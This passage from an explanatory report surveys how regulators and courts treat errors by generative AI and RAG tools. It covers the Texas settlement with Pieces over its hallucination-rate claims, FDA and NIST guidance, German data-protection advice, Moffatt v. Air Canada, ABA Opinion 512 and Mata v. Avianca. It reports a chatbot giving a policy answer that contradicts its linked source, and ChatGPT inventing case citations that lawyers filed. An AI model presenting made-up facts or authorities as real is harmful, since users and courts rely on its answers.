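The advertised figures also didn't make clear whether Pieces was counting severe errors per summary or per claim. Its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The advertised rate would mean fewer than 54 severe errors in total if it was per summary, but up to 1,080 if it was per claim, assuming, for illustration, an average of 20 claims per summary. Either way, the figures excluded every error that Pieces considered less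 serious.

In a press release, the Texas Attorney General (2024) said the rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The alleged violation was of the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The press release doesn't give a corrected rate or describe harm to any patient.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also objected to the press release, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). The company said the agreement concerned only how it reported errors under its own severity scale and didn't mention safety. It added that the industry had no common scale for classifying such errors. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the advertised rates were false.

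Pieces paid no penalty but accepted several duties for five years, which WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) summarises:

- If it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- It must not mislead customers about accuracy, testing or monitoring, or hide financial ties to people who endorse its products.
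- It must tell customers what the product is for, what kind of data and models it used for training, and what limitations it knows of or could reasonably discover. This includes the risk that a wrong output injures a patient.
- It must warn customers about misuses that make errors or harm more likely, and explain how to avoid them.

None of these terms requires Pieces to make fewer errors, but similar terms would have changed some legal vendors' advertising. LexisNexis, for example, would have had to explain next to the words "100% hallucination-free" that the promise covered only the existence of linked cases.

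The agreement binds Pieces but no other company. The state asked a court to approve it in late August 2024 (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). Under the state's consumer law, a breach of the agreement counts as evidence of a violation unless Pieces can rebut it (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*). The agreement doesn't prevent customers from suing under the same law.

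### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts certain software that advises health professionals if they can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA explains how it applies this exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The guidance describes the agency's current thinking and, unlike the law, is not binding.

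The exemption depends on whether doctors can check the answer. A RAG tool that shows its sources has an advantage because a doctor can open the cited trial or guideline, but in practice doctors may not do so. In the experiment on general users, people looked at the citations for fewer than one answer in ten. A source can also support every claim and still not suit the patient, as in the ibuprofen example. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, although such software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

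In its 2026 revision, the FDA also became more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This suits RAG tools, which usually write one answer instead of a list. However, the tool's search determines which options the doctor sees, so if it misses a trial, one treatment could look like the only reasonable choice.

Makers of regulated medical devices commonly follow ISO 14971, an international risk-management standard. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies protective measures, and then evaluates each residual risk and the overall residual risk. If a risk is still too high and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. The manufacturer must also tell users about significant residual risks. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for any device.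 It is voluntary in principle, but US and EU regulators recognise it, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow it.

California has a narrower but binding rule for messages to patients. Since January 2025, hospitals and clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their care have had to disclose this and explain how to reach a human professional, according to a JD Supra article. This gives patients someone to ask, but it helps only those who notice that an answer may be wrong.

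### Advice from NIST and the German authorities

In July 2024 NIST, the US standards institute behind the TREC comparison, published its *Generative AI Profile*, a voluntary guide for all kinds of organisations. NIST calls false but confident output "confabulation" and recommends checking the sources and citations in a system's answers, both before release and during use. It also warns against judging a system from anecdotes or narrow tests. In its broader risk management framework, it asks organisations to document the residual risks for buyers and users. A company that followed this advice would produce much of the information that Articles 13 and 15 will require in the EU, but NIST can't penalise companies that ignore it.

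Germany's data protection authorities issued joint guidance on RAG in October 2025. They accept that retrieval can make answers more accurate and easier to trace to a source. But they stress that retrieval doesn't make a language model lawful if its developer trained it unlawfully on personal data, and that a company has to assess the model and the retrieval system separately.

The guidance is advice, but it interprets the GDPR, the EU's binding data protection law. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and it gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected. If a personnel file wrongly recorded that an employee had already taken her parental leave, the company would have to correct the file and replace the old chunk in the search index. Otherwise the staff assistant could keep repeating the error. The authorities that issued the guidance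 can also impose fines under the GDPR, so a German company has more reason to follow their advice than an American company has to follow NIST's.

### When a company's chatbot is wrong

A regulator can require warnings before anyone relies on a system. If a user relies on it and loses money, a court has to decide whether the user should have known not to.

In February 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in favour of a chatbot user. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterwards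 and was refused the reduction.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer, and that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to think one part was less reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

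The airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model or retrieval. The error still resembles a common RAG failure, in which the answer links to the right document but contradicts it. The tribunal held the airline liable even though the chatbot had linked to the correct policy, which the customer hadn't opened.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves open whether contract terms like Copilot's could shift the loss to the user. Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but didn't submit the relevant part. The case is also easier than many others because the airline was describing its own rules. A search engine that misreports Air Canada's policy doesn't control that policy and has no contract to carry the passenger.

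### When a lawyer relies on AI

Courts expect much more checking from lawyers. In *Formal Opinion 512*, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Lawyers have to understand the limits of the tools they use, protect clients' confidential information and correct false statements they have made to a court. Managers must supervise how their staff use AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states have adopted binding rules based on the ABA's model rules.

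How much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, the ABA says that a lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large number of contracts may not need to review every contract manually if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This is a sensible way to save time, but even if 30 test summaries contain no errors, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

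Under the same opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for time spent using the tool and checking its output, but not for the hours it saved. In the earlier example of a brief with 30 citations, the client would pay for half an hour of drafting and five hours of checking. A lawyer who skipped the checks could bill only for the half hour and would run a greater risk of a fine.

Under a binding rule in federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Judge P. Kevin Castel applied this rule in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, after two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and imposed a $5,000 fine.

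Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Hicks reports that most of these cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, has cited the database by name.

The total can't be used as an error rate for legal AI, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and others wrote with AI, or how many fake cases went unnoticed. It is even less suitable as an error rate for RAG, because many of the decisions concern general chatbots that people used without a search step, as in *Mata*. Tools that take their citations from a database mostly make other mistakes, which are less likely to appear in such a collection. Those mistakes are still not acceptable to a judge. In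 March 2026 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, penalised two lawyers for misrepresentations in their briefs as well as for fake citations.
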